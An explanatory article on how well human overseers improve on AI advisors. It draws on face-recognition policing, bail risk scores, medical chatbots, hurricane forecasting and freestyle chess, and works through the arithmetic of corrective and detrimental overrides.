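# How well people oversee AI advisors under time pressure and when errors are rare

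## How is a human overseer's contribution measured?

An AI advisor is a computer system that recommends an answer or action, and the overseer is the person who sees the recommendation and makes the final decision. Radiologists use such systems to find suspicious areas on scans, courts use them to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, and police officers receive alerts from software that matches faces. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-stakes systems. Such rules are usually based on the idea that a person will catch the system's mistakes and accept its good advice.

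People catch some of an AI advisor's mistakes, but they also reject some of its good advice. How often they do each depends on how much time they have, how often the system errs and how serious the consequences of an error are. Psychologists studied these questions in cockpits and control rooms decades before today's AI systems existed, and that older literature calls the advisor a "decision aid" or "automation". Comparing results across all these settings requires scoring the overseer and the advisor together, by their final decision.

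### An officer and a face match

Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes a simple example from London's Metropolitan Police. The force puts cameras in a busy street, and software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people. When the software finds a likely match, it alerts an officer in a van, and officers nearby may approach the person. In a similar trial at London railway stations, an officer first compares the two faces by eye and then decides whether to engage, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

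According to the Metropolitan Police (2025) in *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, live facial recognition software in London scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and raised ten false alerts. Officers did not stop four of the people wrongly flagged, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested nobody because of a false alert.

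The officers' score depends on which decision counts as final. If it is whether to stop someone, they corrected at most four in ten false alerts. The true figure may be lower, because an officer can also fail to stop a person by losing them in the crowd. If it is whether to arrest, they corrected every false alert. Either score covers only half of the job, because an officer can also wrongly reject a true alert and let a wanted person go. The force's announcement gives no figure for that. Officers can also do little about a wanted person whom the software never flagged.

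### Four outcomes

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, sort decisions by whether the advice was right and whether the person took it. With the names used here, the outcomes are these:

| | Overseer accepts the advice | Overseer overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | correct adherence | detrimental override |
| Advice is wrong | detrimental adherence | corrective override |

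Detrimental adherence is the outcome that gets into the news. In 2024, officers in London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson on a false alert and held him for half an hour, although he showed them several identity documents, South West Londoner reported. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury for a burglary a hundred miles from his home after a face-recognition search matched him to video of the burglar. Choudhury spent ten hours in custody and says the burglar looked about ten years younger than he does. The police deny that the arrest was unlawful and say the software supplied only intelligence, according to Biometric Update's *London testing facial recognition app for police as another false match surfaces*. Detrimental overrides are much less likely to be reported, because a wanted person whom an officer lets go has no reason to complain.

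Researchers use the term automation bias for both following wrong advice (a commission error) and failing to act because the advisor flagged nothing (an omission error), as when an officer lets a fugitive walk past because no alert sounded. Complacency is a habit more than an outcome. A complacent overseer checks a usually reliable system less than its errors warrant, and may do so for months without consequence if the system happens to be right. A wrong arrest doesn't prove complacency either, because the officer may have misunderstood how much weight the advice deserved. In a 2026 British Home Office survey of police who use face recognition, about a third were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification (it does not), according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

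### When the overseer beats the AI alone

Three rates are enough to score the advisor and overseer as a pair. The advisor error rate, q, is the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. The corrective override rate, h, is the share of wrong advice that the overseer replaces with a right answer. The detrimental override rate, f, is the share of right advice that the overseer replaces with a wrong answer. When the advisor is good, h applies to few cases and f to many, so even a small f can add more errors than a large h removes.

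Two sorts of error remain after the overseer has finished: wrong advice that still stands, which makes up q(1 − h) of all cases, and right advice that the overseer has spoilt, which makes up (1 − q)f. So

pair's error rate = q(1 − h) + (1 − q)f

The AI alone errs at rate q. The pair therefore does better than the AI alone exactly when

qh > (1 − q)f, or equivalently h/f > (1 − q)/q

To improve on the advisor's accuracy, an overseer must be much more likely to correct wrong advice than to replace right advice with a wrong answer, and the required ratio rises quickly as the advisor improves. If the advisor errs in 10% of cases, the ratio must be more than 9. At a 1% error rate it must be more than 99, and at 0.1% more than 999.

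Suppose an AI advisor is wrong in 1% of 10,000 cases, so that 100 pieces of advice are wrong and 9,900 are right, and the overseer corrects half of the wrong ones. If the overseer also overturns 1% of the right ones, they fix 50 errors and make 99, and the pair ends with 149 errors where the AI alone would have had 100. If they overturn only 0.4% of the right ones, they fix 50 errors and make about 40, and the pair ends with about 90. In this example, the overseer reduces total errors only if they overturn less than about 0.5% of the right advice.

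The same accounting works for anything that can overrule a default answer. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) applies it to methods that overrule a majority vote, where the change in accuracy equals rescues minus regressions, divided by the number of cases. Overrides that swap one wrong answer for another count as neither. They cannot occur in a yes-or-no task but are common when there are many possible answers, so rejecting wrong advice is not enough to correct it. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on questions where the AI had low confidence, participants who rejected a wrong suggestion reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Only the cases where they reached the right answer count towards h.

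Schoeffer and colleagues derive a limit on overrides in yes-or-no decisions that holds however skilled the overseer is. If the AI is wrong in a fraction q of cases, an overseer who overrides it in more than 2q of cases will be less accurate than the AI alone, because the overrides can correct errors in at most q of cases and introduce errors in the rest, which is more than q. An overseer therefore has to accept at least 80% of the advice to match an advisor that is right 90% of the time, and at least 98% to match one that is right 99% of the time. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that an overseer who cannot tell right advice from wrong can never beat the AI on average, and can match it only by accepting everything.

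Overseers often fall well short of improving on the advice they receive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice that was right in exactly 75% of trials. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. This means they rejected about 28% of the right advice (f) and about 39% of the wrong advice (h). The ratio of h to f was therefore 1.4, but it had to exceed 3 for their overrides to raise accuracy. Their final judgments were right in about 64% of trials, whereas accepting the advice in all sixteen trials would have made them right in 75%.

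### Better than whom?

An overseer's contribution can be measured by comparing the human-AI pair with the person alone or with the AI alone. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone, and synergy means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. A pair can achieve augmentation without synergy. Suppose that the overseer in the example above would err in 5% of cases without advice. With f at 1%, the pair errs in 1.49%, which is much better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. Augmentation is much easier to achieve than synergy; Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which pairs did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

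To claim augmentation, one has to know what the person would have decided without the advice. Some experiments use a separate group without an advisor. Others use an answer-first procedure, in which the overseer commits to an answer before seeing the advice. In an advice-first procedure, the overseer sees the advice before judging the case. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis (2026) review in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 had people answer first. With answer-first data, one can see who changed their mind and in which direction, but *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer matches the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues concentrate on advice-first decisions because many real workplaces never collect an independent human answer. The choice of procedure probably also affects behaviour, since a person who has committed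 to an answer may cling to it.

Two popular measures are the share of cases in which the overseer agrees with the advice and the share in which the overseer switches to it. Eight of the 22 papers used the first, and eight used the second. Neither measures the overseer's contribution. Raees and Papangelis object that they don't show whether the agreement or the switch was correct. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example in which an advisor is right in 7 of 10 cases and the overseer accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. Depending on which 7 the overseer accepts, the pair can be right in 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of cases.

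### When one kind of error costs more

So far every error has counted the same. Let a be the cost of a wrong recommendation that the overseer lets stand, and b the cost of an error that the overseer introduces. The overseer is then worth having, leaving aside the cost of the overseer's own time, when

qha > (1 − q)fb, or h/f > (1 − q)/q × b/a

The overseer described earlier fixed 50 of the AI's 100 errors but made 99 new ones. If an uncaught error does ten times as much harm as a mistaken override, the AI alone causes 100 × 10 = 1,000 units of harm, while the pair causes 50 × 10 + 99 = 599. The overseer who looked harmful therefore reduces total harm, and would do so whenever an uncaught error is more than about twice as harmful as a mistaken override. If a mistaken override is instead ten times as harmful as an uncaught error, even the careful overseer with f at 0.4% increases total harm,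 from 100 units to about 450.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) treats a false warning in a laboratory as friction and a missed hazard as a catastrophe, and concludes that even a mediocre AI is worth adding as a second check. That seems right for laboratory hazards. But the harm from a wrong answer depends on the kind of error, whoever makes it, so the case for overriding depends on what the advisor recommends. Suppose that missing a cancer is fifty times worse than a false alarm, and that the advisor is wrong in 1% of its recommendations of each kind. If both errors were equally harmful, the required ratio of h to f would be 99. When the advisor reports nothing, an override risks only a false alarm and may prevent a miss, so the required ratio drops to about 2. When the advisor reports a cancer, an override risks a miss, and the ratio rises to 4,950. The overseer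 should therefore override freely when the advisor reports nothing and hardly ever when it reports a cancer, a difference that a single accuracy figure for the pair does not show.

### What gives an overseer a chance

An overseer who sees the same evidence as the advisor and reads it less well has little to add. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this point. In its model, people treat the AI's information as independent of their own even when the two overlap, so they count some evidence twice. Using the AI alone becomes the best choice as soon as the AI is more capable than the person if the overlap is severe, but only once it is better by some margin if the overlap is moderate. An overseer therefore contributes most by having information that the advisor lacks. In Thompson's case, the face-recognition software had only his face to go on, while the officers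 had his identity documents in front of them.

A person and an AI can also miss different hazards. In Radpour's example, the person notices 80% of hazards and the AI notices 70%. If their lapses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of cases, compared with 20% for the person alone. For a tired person who notices only half of the hazards, the same AI cuts misses from 50% to 15%. These figures depend on the lapses being independent. If the AI notices only hazards that the person would have noticed anyway, the first person still misses 20%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes that the person acts on every correct warning, which amounts to setting f to zero.

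An overseer's information and tendency to make different errors from the AI help only if the overseer can sometimes tell that a particular piece of advice is wrong. On the low-confidence questions mentioned earlier, participants could do this a little, adopting the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers can miss the relevant cues because the display is badly designed, they have too little time to look, or they lack attention, motivation or training.

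### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, splits this ability from mere willingness to override. Suppose that each piece of advice leaves the overseer with some impression of how fishy it is. Wrong advice seems fishier on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the overseer overrides. In other words, sensitivity is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion is how much evidence the person demands before reporting the rarer kind. With z for the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve,

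d′ = z(h) − z(f) and c = −½[z(h) + z(f)]

An overseer who becomes more suspicious but no more perceptive has a lower criterion and the same sensitivity, so both h and f go up.

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues compared a plain recommendation with a richer display that added separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with an explanation. With the richer display, people accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but people were only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong. The usual measure of that ability, d′, works out at about 0.3 for the plain display and below 0.4 for the richer one. Accuracy rose mostly because people accepted more advice of both kinds, and the advisor was right three times in four.

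*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets and looked at the cases in which the advice contradicted a person's first answer. People took this contradicting advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% alone does not show vigilance, because people also rejected 66% of the right advice. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell right advice from wrong, comes to about 0.4.

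How much sensitivity would be enough? The best possible overseer overrides only when the impression is at least (1 − q)/q times as likely to come from wrong advice as from right advice, so 9 times for an advisor that errs in 10% of cases and 99 times for one that errs in 1%. On the standard model with equal spreads, 10,000 cases then turn out as follows:

| Sensitivity (d′) | Advisor wrong in 1,000 cases | Advisor wrong in 100 cases |
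|---|---|---|
| 1 | fixes 45, makes 31 | practically never overrides |
| 2 | fixes 461, makes 161 | fixes 10, makes 5 |
| 3 | fixes 779, makes 115 | fixes 49, makes 12 |

These are upper limits for someone with a perfectly placed criterion. The overseer who fixed 50 errors and introduced 99 new ones has a d′ of about 2.3, far higher than people showed in either of the studies above, but still did harm because the criterion was too lax. With the same d′ and a stricter criterion, that person could have fixed 22 errors and introduced 10.

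Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar split but measure it in payoffs, so the consequences of decisions are included from the start. They compare the overseer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case and the same two recommendations. Part of the overseer's shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is may fix the first problem but will do little for the second.

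### Rare targets and rare errors

Prevalence is how often the thing being looked for, such as a cancer, a weapon or a wanted person, is present, while the advisor error rate is how often the advice is wrong. Prevalence is tiny in a street full of passers-by. City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests* reports that the Metropolitan Police's barrister compared finding wanted people to looking for "stray needles" in a dense haystack. This low prevalence does not mean that the advice an officer sees is nearly always right.

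Suppose one passer-by in 10,000 is on the watchlist, and the software flags 90% of those who are and one in 100,000 of those who aren't. Among a million faces, it gives 90 true alerts and 10 false ones, so a tenth of its alerts are wrong. If only one passer-by in 100,000 is on the list, the same software gives 9 true alerts and 10 false ones, so more than half of its alerts are wrong. Yet its error rate over all faces falls from 20 in a million to 11, because there are fewer people on the list to miss.

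In the railway trial, the software scanned more than 500,000 faces and raised one alert, which was false, so its error rate was tiny per face but 100% per alert. In a trial in Western Australia, eight of 209 alerts were wrong. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that the police there published this as 0.0009% of the faces scanned. For an officer deciding whether to act on an alert, the relevant figure is 3.8%, and the required ratio of h to f is about 25. In London, the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, by South West Londoner's figures. In 2020, an officer who ignored every alert would have been right more often than the software. To do better than acting on every alert in 2025, an officer had to be about 178 times as likely to dismiss a false alert as a true one, if both errors were equally bad.

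Rare errors are also hard to study. An advisor that errs in 0.1% of cases gives 10 wrong recommendations in 10,000. If the overseer corrects five of them, the true h could plausibly lie anywhere from about 24% to 76%. Estimating f also takes many cases, because the difference between 1% and 0.4%, which decided the worked example, is only 10 against 4 in a thousand pieces of right advice. The used-car experiment gave each participant 16 trials, a quarter of them with wrong advice. An organisation can partly get round the problem by inserting sentinel cases into ordinary work to test or reward checking. These cases have known answers and often come with deliberately wrong advice. They supply enough errors to measure h, but they also make wrong advice more common, and an overseer who sees it every hour may not check in the same way as one who sees it twice a year.

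## How often does a person with an AI advisor beat both?

Laboratory experiments can avoid the problem of rare errors by using advisors that err often. Researchers have run hundreds of such experiments, and two large reviews found that, on average, a person with an AI advisor does better than the person alone but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Some pairs do beat both, in experiments and at work, and they tend to share a few features.

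### The average result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, started from 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well the person did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. These papers contain 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or performance measures, which gave 370 comparisons.

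Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g to put accuracy, error and quality on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual results, with a correction for small samples. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the person and the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) but better than the person alone (g = 0.64). If an AI is right 75% of the time on some task, people are less accurate, and scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, these averages would put the pair at about 72.7% and the person alone at about 66.3%.

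The better performer is a demanding standard of comparison. An experimenter can identify the better performer after seeing the results, but a hospital or court that has tested neither has to guess. The review also counts all errors equally, although Vaccaro and colleagues point out that in radiology or bail decisions a few errors can do far more harm than the rest.

The average is also a poor guide to any particular arrangement, because about 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the experiments rather than sampling noise. The figure of 0.64 may be too high, because smaller studies reported larger improvements over the person alone, which can happen when journals prefer positive results. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such pattern in the comparison with the better performer.

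### Who was better to begin with

The best predictor of whether the pair beat both the person and the AI was which of them did better alone. When the person was better, the pair beat both, with an average g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair beat the person by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54. Roughly, the advice took people a little over halfway from their own level to the AI's.

The person made the final decision in more than 95% of these arrangements. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the advice, although they did not test this. If they are right, synergy becomes less likely as AI systems overtake people at more tasks, at least where the person only accepts or rejects an answer.

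The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pair did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or code, the pair did better by 0.19, but that estimate comes from only 34 comparisons, and the true difference could easily be zero. Vaccaro and colleagues think creation tasks suit pairs because a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. An overseer who accepts or rejects a recommendation is doing a decision task, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure for oversight.

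In this review, neither explaining the AI's advice to overseers nor showing them how confident the AI was in it made a significant difference.

### Newer AI systems

The AI systems in those experiments are old, and most were simple classifiers. The results may be changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

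The same three researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the results, and will keep adding new studies. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53. Only 171 of the comparisons came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, pairs fell short of the better of the person and the AI working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the eight experiments that the researchers flagged as outliers. The average loss therefore persisted with generative AI, although the estimate depends on only 54 experiments.

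An automated review can miss studies or misread them. A second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the later decisions about what to include, and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to publish, so most of the experiments probably used models well behind today's best.

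Two of the secondary findings differ from the 2024 review. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, and pairs did better on both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as hypotheses because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and because studies that share one feature often share others.

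### Does feedback change the result?

An overseer can only learn when to distrust an advisor by finding out when it was wrong, and most experiments didn't tell participants. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical experiment was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on answers. Only 10 of the papers gave outcome feedback, meaning that participants learned the correct answer.

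The average g for synergy was 0.12 when participants got feedback and −0.17 when they did not. The difference was larger when the AI explained its advice, with averages of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Feedback made no clear difference when the AI gave advice without explanations. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can check them against what happened. This would explain why the 2024 review found no effect of explanations, since most of the people it averaged over had no way to learn from them.

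The evidence is thin, however. The positive estimate for explanations with feedback comes from 24 comparisons, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. One paper supplied more than a third of all the comparisons with feedback. No study compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

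People also learn little from feedback about an advisor that rarely errs. Over 30 trials with an advisor that is wrong 1% of the time, about three in four participants would see no errors. And in many jobs, people never learn the right answer, or learn it only for some cases.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In most of these experiments the advisor is given the whole case, but someone who asks a chatbot about their symptoms has to describe the case first. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested this situation. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers asked 1,298 British adults to act as the patient, choose a course of action and name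 the conditions they had in mind. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

Given the full scenarios, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in under 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

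In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, so roughly 26 points were lost before anyone had to accept or reject a suggestion. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. About another 34 points were lost because people did not include the relevant condition in their final answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people finally listed, 38.7% were relevant, so people were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

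Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed most of the problem.

The study's participants were acting, and a frightened person with a real headache might ask more questions or fewer. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues caution that higher scores for the AI alone may just widen the gap between its scores and those of the people who use it.

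### Judges who overrule a risk score

Bail judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial. In a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, they receive a report on each defendant with a recommendation to release or detain and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for being arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 of these cases, decided by 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The hearings usually lasted under five minutes, but the judges generally decided beforehand, based on the report. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

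It is hard to tell whether these overrides were right, because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if free. Angelova and colleagues relied on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random within each shift, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers used the variation in misconduct rates between stricter and more lenient judges to estimate how often all the defendants below a given risk score would have missed court or been arrested if released, and so how the algorithm would have done if it had made the decisions itself. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, so that a judge who just preferred to detain more people did not count as less accurate.

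The judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69% did worse than if they had released people at random. Releasing everybody would have led to an estimated misconduct rate of about 14.7% (with a standard error of one percentage point), compared with 15.9% among the people the judges released. If that estimate is right, the people the judges detained were less risky on average than the people they released.

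Other goals probably don't explain the judges' results. By law, the judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones. The algorithm was a simple points system, and the share of judges who did worse rose to 95% when they were compared with a more sophisticated one.

About a tenth of the judges did better than the algorithm. The standard error on this share is six percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 20%. The differences between judges seem to reflect skill, because a judge who was one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

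Angelova and colleagues then looked for what the better judges did differently. These judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records, but they made different use of information that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges paid more attention to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, and less to strong ones, such as a pretrial officer's warning that a defendant had threatened a witness. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to race and other demographic factors.

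The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was about 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Years of experience, gender and political party did not predict which group a judge fell into, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

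These comparisons are only suggestive. There were few judges, and the researchers put a judge in the better group unless they estimated at least a 90% probability that the judge was worse than the algorithm, so some judges in that group probably were worse.

Making judges defer more to the algorithm did not obviously help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little.

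### Hurricane forecasters

Unlike judges, forecasters always find out whether they were right. Specialists at the US National Hurricane Center consult many models before deciding on the official forecast of each storm's track and strength. They began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 the center added Google DeepMind's model to some of the blended forecasts they consult, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. The official forecast is therefore made by a person with several advisors, one of which is very good.

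Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's storm-track forecasts beat the official ones by as much as 30% at five days ahead, based on data up to September 6, 2026. The two were about level on storm strength. The figures come from an analysis by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. They combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and most of the storms were in the Pacific. They leave out the rest of the season, including Isaias, the only Atlantic hurricane of the year, so the final margin may be different.

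The center's staff view the official forecast more favourably. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett said that it beats any individual model over many storms. That may well have been true of earlier models, but the center's own review of the 2025 Atlantic season, *Verification 2025* (National Hurricane Center, 2026), found the DeepMind model slightly better than the official forecast at short range. Across the Atlantic and Pacific that year, two AI models had lower track errors than the official forecast, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

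Part of the shortfall is deliberate. Models can shift a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, which makes it hard to plan an evacuation. Forecasters therefore move gradually until they are sure that a shift is real, and the center accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had smaller track errors overall, but it jumped around before settling on an eastward shift, while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had homed in on the track sooner. Average track error doesn't measure this steadiness, and judging whether it was worth the lost accuracy would take a separate measure of how people used the forecasts.

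### What separates the successes from the failures

Overriding raises accuracy only when the ratio of corrective to detrimental override rates, h/f, exceeds (1 − q)/q, where q is the AI's error rate. Two results in the 2024 review show how much h/f can differ between tasks. One study used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) for each task, so h had to be more than 2.7 times f in each. The last column gives the limits that the accuracy figures place on the actual ratio.

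| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Pair | h/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | at most 2.4 |
| Classifying bird images | 73% | 81% | 90% | at least 7.3 |

To reach 90% on the bird images, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors and changed at most 14% of its right answers to wrong ones. People who could spot only 55% of fake reviews by themselves had little basis for overriding the AI when they disagreed with it. This fits the idea that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to override the AI. But with only two tasks to compare, the explanation may instead be that the bird images the AI got wrong happened to be easy for people.

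However, a person can improve on an AI's decisions without being better than the AI overall. The better bail judges improved on the algorithm even though they saw the same reports and overrode it about as often as the judges who made things worse. At a fixed release rate, overriding the algorithm means detaining one defendant it would have released and releasing another it would have detained. This helps only if the first was more likely to offend than the second. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but the better ones seem to have used the relevant facts and ignored the irrelevant ones.

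A hurricane track is never simply right or wrong, and a forecaster can move part of the way from the model's position towards their own. Let s be the typical size of the model's error, t the typical size of the error the forecaster would make without it, and ρ the correlation between the two errors. If neither is biased, moving a little towards the forecaster's view reduces the average squared error when

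ρ < s/t

If the model's errors are 70% as large as the forecaster's, the forecaster's view still deserves some weight if the correlation between their errors is below 0.7. Forecasters rely on the same observations as the model and on many of the same older models as one another, which probably raises the correlation. The best forecasts of storm strength in 2026 came from a formula called HCCA, which blends several models and corrects their known biases. It benefits from combining models with different errors, without anyone judging each case.

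An overseer who knows in advance where the advisor is weak has a much easier job. An advisor that errs in only 1% of all cases may err in 40% of some recognisable group. Within that group, h needs to be only 1.5 times f, and the overseer can accept the advice everywhere else. In 2025, the European weather centre's AI model beat the official forecast on storm tracks but was useless on storm strength, so a forecaster could use it only for tracks, without having to spot individual mistakes.

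Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 review divided the work like this, giving the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those 3, the pairs beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.22 on average, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87.

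## What do chess and other games show?

Chess has the longest record of people competing with help from AI advisors that play better than they do. Chess programs, usually called engines, overtook the best human players in the years after 1997, and since 1998 some tournaments have let players consult engines during the game.

Games avoid several problems that make oversight hard to study elsewhere. Players and engines earn ratings from their results, so researchers know in advance how strong the advisor is. On the usual Elo scale, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to win about 91% of the points. Researchers can also use a strong engine to evaluate every move, whereas bail decisions are hard to evaluate. The rules also set how long each side may think.

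The player and the engine also work from the same board. A police officer can check a suspect's identity documents, which face-recognition software doesn't use, but a chess player has little information that the engine lacks, apart from the opponent's habits. A player who improves on a stronger engine must therefore be using the same information differently.

Chess also differs from most oversight in other ways. Players can choose any legal move rather than only accept or reject a suggested one, their opponent usually has an engine too, and the worst a mistake can do is lose the game.

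### Advanced and freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010), he recalls wondering what would happen if people and computers played as partners. In 1998 he introduced advanced chess, in which each player consults a chess engine. Some of the world's top players competed this way in León, Spain, until 2002.

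Freestyle chess went further and allowed any combination of people and machines, including a machine alone. The PAL Group, a company in Abu Dhabi, sponsored eight online freestyle tournaments between 2005 and 2008. In the first, each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, or about 75 seconds a move in a 60-move game. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005), two versions of Hydra, a chess machine with far more computing power than its rivals, entered and neither reached the quarter-finals. Some people had expected Hydra to reach the final easily. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Only one was a machine playing without human help, and it lost to a grandmaster who had a less powerful computer.

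Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the freestyle tournament using three ordinary computers. They were rated around 1,700 and 1,400, typical of club players. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a Russian grandmaster and his strong colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final, and that some grandmasters in the event were rated 1,000 points above them. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent would be expected to score about one point in 300 games.

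Kasparov concluded from this result that a weak player with a machine and a good process beats both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process. Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes the passage.

One tournament with about 50 entrants is weak evidence for this, since somebody has to win and an unexpected winner attracts attention. But Cramton also qualified for the final of the eighth tournament, so he was probably not just lucky. Krakowski and colleagues later compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments and found no relationship between the two.

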